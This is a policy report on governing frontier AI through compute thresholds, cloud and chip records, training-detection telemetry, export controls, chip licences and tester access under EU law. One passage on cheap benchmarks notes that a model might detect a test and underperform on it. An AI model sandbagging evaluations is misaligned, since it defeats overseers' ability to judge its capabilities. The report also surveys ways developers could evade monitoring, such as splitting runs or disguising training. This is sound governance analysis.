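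If the law required thorough testing only for models with dangerous abilities, someone would have to test each model thoroughly to find out whether the requirement applied. The US centre has too few people, and too little time before each release, to examine every model that might qualify. If developers did the tests instead, each would decide whether the law applied to its own product, and would have fewer duties if it made only a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous ability. Weak testing doesn't help a developer avoid a compute threshold, although such thresholds have many faults.

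Cheap benchmarks are a partial solution. A regulator could require every developer above a low compute threshold to run a standard set of questions, at a cost of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and have its experts examine only the models that score above a certain level. This would catch an efficiently trained model that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses. It would work less well for a specialised danger that general questions don't reveal, or for a model that detects the test and underperforms on it. It also can't identify a dangerous model before it is trained.

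### Tests based on the company

Another option is to regulate developers by size. SB 53's revenue test is easy to check, since companies already report revenue for tax. It spares small firms more reliably than a compute threshold does, because they don't become covered as training gets cheaper. But it would also spare a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. California uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company with a very successful launch could avoid the stricter duties until the following year.

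Research spending reveals such a company sooner. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, would apply to developers that have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting compute and pay. From April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and would have to wait before using a new model to automate that research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

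The spending test suits those duties because they concern what happens inside a company before it releases anything. The FLOP threshold matters much less in this bill than in SB 53, because it only has to exclude companies that spend heavily on AI research without building large models. An error of a factor of two or three would therefore seldom change who is covered. But spending is harder to verify than revenue, because a company could classify some of its research as product development or rent chips from a parent company at an artificially low price.

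The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of scale, including $1 billion in capital raised, $500 million a year in research spending and a training run above 10^26 FLOP. It also requires a company to control a sufficiently capable model. A new state commission would define how capable the model must be, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The commission would therefore need its own testers before it could apply the law with confidence.

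Company tests are easier to apply than capability tests, but they would miss a small company that found a much more efficient way to train. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

In the state's first review, the technology department will have to weigh these options under rules that favour simple numbers. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Last year's revenue does well on all three criteria. Compute does well on the first two, but Kaplan's disclosure shows how badly outsiders can misjudge it. A capability test does poorly on all three, at least until more people can run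 one.

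## What can regulators learn from chip sellers and cloud companies?

A regulator can check a developer's account of how much compute it used against other companies' records. Chip makers know who bought their chips, and compute providers know who rented them and for how long. Collecting these records takes some staff and a secure database, but no large computer. Researchers and governments have proposed four main ways to collect this information: a register of advanced chips, reports of large clusters, identity checks on cloud customers, and notice of large training runs.

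These tools can show a regulator where a frontier model may be in training, but someone still has to test the model to find out whether it's dangerous.

### One training run, three sets of records

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100 chips from a cloud company for 90 days to train one model. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the rent comes to about $156 million. The servers draw about 51 megawatts, not counting cooling.

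| | Chip seller knows | Compute provider knows | Developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | That the cloud company bought the chips, and where they went | The customer's name and payment details, the number of chips and how they are connected | The planned size of the model, its training data and its purpose |
| During the run | Usually nothing | Hours of use, power and network traffic | How well the model is learning, and the results of early tests |
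| After the run | Nothing, unless someone resells the chips | The most compute the run could have used | The actual compute, and the model's abilities as far as anyone has tested them |

The seller may never learn the developer's name, because its own customer is the cloud company. The provider can estimate the size of the run, which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time the customer had them:

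- At top speed: 40,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.
- At 40 per cent of top speed: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- At 30 per cent of top speed: 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first figure is an upper limit, taken from billing records that a customer can hardly falsify. But those records don't show how much of the chips' capacity the customer used, which in this case determines whether the run crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The provider could narrow the range by measuring chip activity, memory traffic and power, but it would also need to know which number format the developer used. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, well over the 32,000 to 43,000 that the rates above imply.

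A customer's total bill is much less informative if the customer is always training something. Anthropic had access to about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent of top speed, that much hardware could perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. Regulators therefore can't use Anthropic's bills to confirm Kaplan's statement that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 operations. Its providers would have to work out which chips worked on which job. They could do this from the traffic between servers, for example, because chips that train the same model constantly exchange data.

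### Registers of chips, clusters and customers

An international chip registry would show who holds a chip after its first sale. Sastry and colleagues describe a ledger in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an advanced AI chip. Inspectors could then compare the ledger with the chips in a data centre and find out who had diverted any missing ones. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to copy. Tiny physical differences between chips could serve as fingerprints, though nobody has settled how to do this cheaply. Unregistered "ghost chips" would be a small problem because so few factories can make advanced chips.

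A new registry would initially miss the millions of chips that companies already own. It would also give governments information that they could misuse, so Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small buyers. Sellers already have to investigate their customers to some extent. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters and resellers to check where a customer and its parent company are headquartered, because US export controls depend on it.

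Regulators could use reports of clusters to learn which sites are large enough for frontier training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that had fast enough networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. Companies would not have had to report the 40,000-chip cluster in the example, although it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 72 days.

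The EU has a much lower threshold for reports meant to measure energy performance. Since 2024, according to Heim and colleagues, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy use and data traffic. About 390 H100s would draw that much power. These reports could help a regulator find large sites, but they don't identify the customers.

To find out who a customer is, a regulator needs the provider's identity checks, often called "know your customer" after similar rules for banks. Cloud companies already collect customers' names, tax numbers, bank details and internet addresses. A determined customer can fake much of this or rent through a shell company. Heim and colleagues point to banks' practice of investigating who ultimately owns a high-risk customer. This would be too expensive for every cloud account, but it could be limited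 to the few customers who ask for tens of thousands of chips.

### Telling training from other work

A customer with 40,000 chips might be training one large model, training several small ones or running a chatbot for millions of people. Some of the differences are visible from outside. A cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. Training also keeps the chips busy fairly steadily. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, six compute providers said that providers often already collect data on network traffic and chip use to improve their services.

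According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), reliably distinguishing between training, inference and other work was still an unsolved problem. Experiments in 2026 suggest that doing this is fairly easy when nobody tries to hide the training.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a statistical model to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips produce routinely, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The model was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other jobs. On the disguised jobs that were hardest to detect, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Wrongly flagging 3 per cent of other jobs would produce many false alarms across a whole cloud, but a provider could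 limit the checks to the few customers with enough chips for a frontier run.

These readings work best when the developer rents its chips, because the cloud company controls the hardware. A developer that owns its chips could send a regulator fake readings, or old ones from a harmless job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured power externally, with a sensor clamped around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tried several ways of disguising training. Some made it harder to recognise, but all of them slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent.

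A regulator could not practically fit a sensor to each of 40,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one power meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. This rhythm changes as hardware heats up or slows down, and their method tracks the changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

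The most successful disguise hid many five-minute stretches of training, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs over a full day. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. If the same held for the run in the example, its cost would rise from $156 million to between $300 million and $570 million. A company would probably find that too expensive, though a government with a secret military project might not.

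None of these experiments took place on a working cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data. Their meter also detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they may come to look more alike as the technology changes.

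Even with a perfect classifier, the regulator would learn only that training was taking place. Training a model to design viruses could produce the same power readings as training one to translate poetry. A provider could learn what data a customer used or which safety tests the customer ran only if it looked at the customer's code and data, or if the customer proved these facts in some other way.

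### The American proposals and the duties now in force

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained large AI models (Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024)). Companies would have had a year after the rule became final to set up the checks, according to Mondaq (2024). BSA, a software industry group, asked for changes to the identity checks (Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024)).

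That September the department proposed a second rule, which would have required American developers and owners of large clusters to report to it every quarter. The rule was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and it never took effect. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) points out that the customer-identification rule had a second legal basis, an order from January 2021. Commerce may therefore still be able to require the identity checks, but there is no sign that it has finalized the rule.

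The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made a third attempt. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, BIS told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if customers from most foreign countries wanted help training a model whose weights the rule controlled. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, it rescinded most of the rule, including the category of controlled weights that the warning depended on.

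The duties that do exist serve other purposes or fall on other companies. Under the EU's notification duty, a regulator does hear about large training runs, but from the developer itself. In the United States, the main duties come from export controls:

- Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries.
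- Exporters that ship such chips to American-owned buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand can avoid another licence requirement, but they have to report the transactions.
- Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, Chinese buyers of certain chips must screen their own remote customers.

The first two come from the same rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations.

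This limit is far lower than the 100,000 chips in Biden's order. An exporter now has good reason to ask a data centre who its large customers are, and BIS will learn about some of them from licence applications. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. But BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. An American developer can rent 40,000 chips without triggering the rule. None of these duties requires a cloud company to tell a safety regulator that a customer is training a large model.

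### Trade secrets and private data centres

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, and would lose business if they broke that promise for a regulator. Heim and colleagues argue that billing and power records are enough for most checks, and suggest that a provider report a customer only when it has reason to suspect a violation. For more detailed questions, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests confidential computing, which relies on the same kind of secure enclave that could protect testers' questions. A customer could use it to prove certain facts about a job without revealing anything else. In principle, the customer could prove that it ran a particular safety test, but this is far from routine.

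A regulator's records would be sensitive even if they contained no code, because they would show who was training what, where and on what scale. Sastry and colleagues warn that this would attract commercial and foreign spies. Employees could also take the knowledge to a competitor. Collecting less information would reduce both risks, which is a good argument for limiting reports to very large customers.

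Cloud records are less useful when the developer owns its data centres, because the company would be reporting on itself. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about 52 per cent of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025, and their parent companies own most of their chips. Providers with large investments in a developer, such as Amazon in Anthropic, also have a reason to overlook a violation. Heim and colleagues propose that the same duties apply to compute a company supplies to itself, backed by whistleblower protection and, if necessary, inspections. A power meter that the regulator controls would help because the regulator wouldn't have to trust the owner, but it would need a legal right to install the meter.

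### Splitting a run or moving it abroad

A developer could also divide a run among several providers. If four companies each supplied 10,000 of the chips in the example, each would calculate that its share used at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer would need more than ten providers to hide a next-generation model this way, because each generation took about ten times as much compute as the last. Their argument is weaker now that some of the best models take fewer than 10^26 operations, because a developer can stay below the threshold without splitting the run.

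The other suggestions are more convincing. Providers could report how fast a customer is using compute as well as the total. They could also compare records through a system that protects trade secrets, though competition law might limit what they could share. The parts of a run divided between providers have to exchange data, so unusually heavy traffic to another company's data centre would be a clue.

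The last way to avoid reporting is to train in a country that doesn't require it. Heim and colleagues want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering, and suggest that countries might have to join it before they could buy advanced chips. They concede that some governments would rather attract business with looser rules. Even allies may object to sharing customer records, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States.

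Britain would have particular trouble acting alone. Its AI Security Institute mostly wants to know about American models, and a British reporting law would reveal little about a model that an American company trains in Texas. The institute would need the US government to collect the records and agree to share them.

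## Can the supply of chips be used to enforce safety rules?

Governments can use chips to enforce rules as well as to gather information. If a developer needs new chips or cloud time to compete, a government that can withhold them can set conditions, such as requiring the developer to let outsiders test its models. No government is known to have done this. The United States has the most power over chip supply, but it uses that power mainly to hold back AI development in China, and its chip controls don't require safety evaluations.

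A developer that couldn't get new chips would fall behind quickly. If OpenAI had received no new chips in 2025, it would have finished the year with 22 per cent of the compute it actually had. Losing cloud access would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic even sooner, because they rent most of their hardware.

But developers also use these chips to run their products, so a regulator that cut off a company's cloud service over a late safety report would also cut off millions of customers. Developers might reasonably doubt that a regulator would go that far. Withholding the next delivery of chips is a more believable threat, and for a minor breach a fine is more believable still.

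### Countries, companies and conditions

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and other countries that it has placed under an arms embargo. These rules treat all developers in a country alike. A Chinese lab that submitted every model for independent testing would find it no easier to buy chips than a lab that tested nothing, so the rules give neither lab a reason to be careful.

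A government can also deny chips to a particular company. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms during an investigation into rerouted chips. A government could in principle do the same to a developer that refused to have its models tested. But a company can often get compute through someone else. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

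A conditional licence suits safety rules better, because a company can earn it by following them. But it only influences buyers who could still get the chips. A government that bans all sales to China cannot offer Chinese labs chips in return for testing, so trying to slow China down conflicts with trying to make its labs safer.

Export licences also don't cover the developers that matter most to testers. They apply to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so they don't affect an American company that buys its chips and trains its models at home. Congress would need to pass a new law to put conditions on domestic supply. That law could require the testing directly and penalize companies that refuse by cutting off their chips.

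### Closing the route through foreign data centres

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. BIS had held since January 2009 that providing cloud computing wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule, which limits Chinese customers to about 750 H100s, narrows this exemption.

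BIS anticipated some ways around the limit. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule adds up the compute in data centres linked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several buildings. The rule also covers data centres that change customers after the chips arrive, and American chips inside foreign-made servers. But it depends on what the supplier knows, so a customer that conceals its Chinese parent company might escape it.

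The case of Moonshot, a Chinese lab, shows why the US government cared about remote access. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", and had bought servers containing them. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Chinese firms aren't allowed to buy. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

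The new rule may slow Moonshot down considerably. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but one source said the rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

Unnamed people made these predictions a week after the rule took effect. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had made it harder to train on their models' answers, so the rule can't be the only cause of the delay. The predictions suggest that denying compute can slow a capable lab, but not that either lab will test its models more carefully as a result.

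Congress may soon add stricter controls. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three measures and that Congress was on track to pass it within days:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
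- The Chip Security Act would require ways to check whether exported chips have been diverted.
- The Match Act is aimed at the equipment used to make chips, such as ASML's machines.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that China can still buy H200s, which are one generation older than Blackwells, if the US government approves the sale. The three measures concern where chips and equipment go, and none would make a developer submit a model for safety tests.

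### The closest precedents for conditional supply

The United States has attached conditions to chip sales before, mostly to stop theft and diversion.

| Arrangement | Who could buy | Main conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Approved data centre operators in most countries | Cybersecurity, guarded buildings, vetted staff, regular reports | Never enforced; mostly rescinded in November 2026 |
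| Gulf approvals, November 2025 | G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each | Security and reporting requirements | Approved in November 2025 |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Approved buyers in China | Security procedures, screening of remote customers, independent tests of the chips | Case-by-case approval |

The AI Diffusion Rule comes closest to a safety condition. It capped the number of chips that most countries could buy, but let approved operators buy many more if they protected their data centres to a high standard. That protection would also have made it harder to steal the weights of a dangerous model. Operators didn't have to show that the models they trained were safe.

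The H200 rule requires independent testing, in which a laboratory in the United States checks the chips' performance before export. BIS could write a similar condition for models, such as giving an approved tester 20 working days with each new frontier model. It would then need enough testers. The US centre has money for about 22 staff, and developers would object strongly if a shortage of testers delayed their chips.

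A licence condition is also easiest to enforce before the chips arrive. If G42 broke its promises, the Commerce Department could refuse the next shipment, but it couldn't easily take back the chips G42 already had. This is one reason researchers have looked for ways to enforce conditions through the chip itself.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

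**Greatest distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and checks their location from a server in nearby Singapore. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. If smugglers had taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip that is still in Johor seem too far away, but it can't make any chip seem closer than it is.

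Smugglers could extract the secret key and have another computer in Malaysia answer for the chip. They could also keep the chip offline, but the missing replies would be a warning. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't detect a Thai data centre renting its chips to a Chinese lab.

The technology for tracking chips' locations is probably close to ready, although the evidence comes mostly from interested parties. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia's own staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report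 Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* calls the principles of location verification simple, but GeoComply sells this kind of technology.

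The Chip Security Act has become less demanding since it was introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, when it required location verification within 180 days. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed periodic inspections instead of location checks as the mechanism for detecting diversion. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June gave the Commerce Department a year to require such a mechanism.

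Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, rightly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that predictable inspections give smugglers time to prepare. In one US case, smugglers allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who only counted machines and read labels could have missed this. A dummy server couldn't produce a real chip's signed reply unless someone had stolen the chip's key.

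### Metering and renewable licences

Location checks could enforce a rule about where chips may go, but a safety regulator would care more about what developers do with them. One idea is to have each chip count its operations and stop when it reaches a quota. If 40,000 H100s each had a quota of 2 × 10^21 operations, together they could perform 8 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. The developer would have to request a higher quota before it could finish a larger run.

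Chips already record how busy they are, but engineers designed those counters to help operators, not to resist tampering by the owner. The owner might reset the count or replace the software that reads it. A simple meter also can't distinguish training from inference, so a company would use up its quota by serving customers.

A renewable licence works more like a subscription. The chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid digital permit, signed by its maker or a regulator, and it slows down or stops when the permit expires. With 30-day permits, the 40,000 chips would need two renewals during a run of 10^26 operations, which takes them about 72 days at 40 per cent of top speed:

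- Day 30: first renewal, after about 4 × 10^25 operations.
- Day 60: second renewal, after about 8 × 10^25 operations.
- Day 72: the run reaches 10^26 operations.

A regulator could require developers to give testers an early version of the model before it renews their permits. This would tie chip supply directly to safety testing, and it would work on chips that the developer already had. The regulator would need to decide quickly, because a late renewal could leave 40,000 chips idle at a rental cost of about $1.7 million a day.

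Parts of this technology already exist. Many chips run only software that carries the maker's digital signature, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But no AI chip on general sale is known to need a regulator's permission to keep running. An attacker could try to forge permits, turn back the chip's clock or find a fault in its software.

Nvidia's experience with a simpler restriction is discouraging. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its gaming chips could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it on others. A chip maker could protect AI chips better, but a government or a large company would try much harder than the miners did to break that protection.

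The Chip Security Act would not require metering or renewable licences. The Senate version would require the Commerce and Defense Departments to study the feasibility of changing how diverted chips work, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. That study could lead to a remote off-switch, but the bill would not require one.

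Heim and colleagues describe a more targeted design, in which each chip would have fast connections to only a few others. An evaluator could still run a large model on 16 chips, but a developer would struggle to connect the tens of thousands used in frontier training. Such chips didn't exist when they wrote in 2024. The limit would also become less effective as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

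### Smuggling, Chinese chips and better algorithms

Smuggling already weakens the controls. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

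But smuggling a few servers is much easier than smuggling enough to train a frontier model. A cluster of 40,000 H100s needs 5,000 eight-chip servers, along with networking equipment, spare parts and about 51 megawatts of power. Controls can therefore make frontier training slow and expensive even if some chips are smuggled, but they can't keep chips away from someone who only wants to run or fine-tune a stolen model.

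Strict controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Huawei already does. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. If a lab no longer needed American chips, the United States could not influence its safety practices by threatening to withhold a licence. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines makes decoupling slower and more expensive, but it also gives China a strong reason to develop its own machines.

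More efficient models could also weaken the controls, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. On 23 November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI claims that a new design lets the model match others three to four times its size.

Heim and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few developers with a lot of compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving them. This is less reassuring now that some of the best models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. A lab with enough chips to train one good model may still lack enough for the experiments that lead to the next, so losing supply would hurt it even if each run needed less compute. Still, controlling chips will keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach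 for only a few years at best.

### Who would control the off-switch?

Whoever controlled a remote switch on every advanced chip could abuse it. A government could shut down a critic's data centre or threaten an ally during a trade dispute. Criminals or foreign spies might also learn to use it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that American hospitals, companies and military bases would have the same chips, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal where the chips are or let an attacker disable them.

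Governments have already used chip licences for purposes other than safety. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That condition raises money but doesn't make dangerous models any safer. Allies also have reason to worry, because the export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's finished models in June 2026 cut off customers around the world.

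One possible safeguard is shared control, in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a system, and Heim and colleagues compare it to the coded locks on nuclear weapons but call the idea speculative. It would make it harder for one government to misuse the switch. But it could also let one government block a harmless project in another country, and the parties would have to agree on which runs were risky.

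Ordinary legal safeguards are easier to introduce. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the controls regularly, protecting private information and limiting what regulators can do. Heim and colleagues add public consultation, appeals to a court, protection for whistleblowers and independent inspectors inside the regulator. BIS gave the public little say before it introduced the remote-access rule, which took effect on the day it was published. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

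Sastry and colleagues also want governments to restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm justifies it. Most laws punish people after they cause damage. This approach works poorly for a catastrophe that no company could pay for, but well enough for many everyday problems with AI, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. An off-switch would therefore be hard to justify for anything except the most serious risks.

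### What happens to small developers and outside testers?

Chip controls could also make independent evaluation harder. Under the November 2026 rule, a Brazilian university that wants 16 H100s to test a model with a trillion weights may have to wait for an export licence, even though it needs only about a fiftieth of the compute that BIS calls "significant" for a Chinese company. The university could rent chips from a cloud company, but would then depend on that company's prices and rules.

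Large companies can hire lawyers to handle licences and can order chips well in advance. A small developer or a non-profit tester usually can't. If every chip also needed a monthly permit, a missed renewal could ruin an experiment or use up the few days a tester had with a new model.

The first safeguard Sastry and colleagues list is to exclude small-scale computing from regulation. The AI Diffusion Rule did this by exempting orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year from its licence requirement. A similar exemption would cover almost any evaluator, including the 512-chip cluster proposed for the US centre, but would allow far too few chips for a frontier training run. Regulators would have to watch for smugglers who placed many small orders under different names.

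Controls may help testers outside China in the short term. After the remote-access rule, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 in late November. The drop may have had other causes, and a 7 per cent discount wouldn't change what most testers can afford.

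## Can developers be made to supply access and compute to outside testers?

Outside testers most often lack the model and the chips to run it, and developers already have both. The most direct way to improve independent evaluation would be to make developers share them. Governments could do this in several ways, each of which would relieve a different shortage.

Regulators could require a developer to reserve some of its own hardware for testers. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Setting aside 200 of them, about 0.01 per cent, would cost roughly $3.2 million a year at its estimated 2025 rates. On those chips, testers could run 12 copies of a trillion-weight model, or fine-tune all the weights of one. Testers wouldn't compete with paying customers for capacity, and the weights would stay on the developer's servers.

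Free credits are easier to arrange, because the developer only has to let a tester use its paid API without charge. Credits help a university group with little money, but they don't help a tester who is held up by a cap on requests. They also work only with the developer's own models. If the API price includes a profit, credits cost the developer less than their face value.

Under a levy, developers would instead pay the government or an independent fund, which would cover testers' salaries, rented chips and API fees. But the money alone wouldn't give testers access to unreleased models.

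Governments could also make access a condition of something developers want. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, for example, gives some companies up to a million GPU-hours each, and could ask in return for four weeks of testing before release. Frontier developers have far more compute than that, so they could turn the offer down. They would find it harder to turn down a grid connection or a building permit, but these often go to the data centre's owner, a cloud company that doesn't control the model.

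### The European Commission's power to test models

The EU already has a legal power to demand access. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an official page with the current text of that part of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two reasons:

- It needs to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, and the information it has already requested isn't enough.
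- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the Act's panel of independent scientists has raised an alert.

The office must first consult a board of member state representatives. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and set a deadline. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out what the Commission can ask for, including the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. A secure enclave would protect the questions better, because without one the Commission has to trust that the developer has switched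 the logs off.

A request can also set a minimum speed, which comes close to a legal right to compute. The tester in the earlier example, limited to 50,000 tokens a minute, needed more than a week to run the EarthVerse benchmark eight times, which takes about 524 million tokens. Finishing in five days would require about 73,000 tokens a minute, and the Commission could set that rate in its decision. The regulation has no rule on who pays for the tokens, though either side could easily afford the bill of roughly $6,400.

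Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can stop a developer from putting a model on the market if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to people's health. A developer with €10 billion in yearly sales could also be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times the price of a basic outside audit.

The Commission needs a particular reason to use these powers, so they don't lead to routine testing of every new model. It also needs staff to use them. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They noted that Britain's AI Security Institute, although it had no regulation to enforce, had hired leading specialists by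 paying more than usual government salaries and recruiting much faster.

### What the code of practice promises testers

The code itself covers ordinary tests, which developers arrange without an order from the Commission. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. The evaluators should get:

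- suitable access, which can include activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most tests;
- "adequate compute budgets" for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- engineering help, for instance to fix bugs that make a model look weaker than it is.

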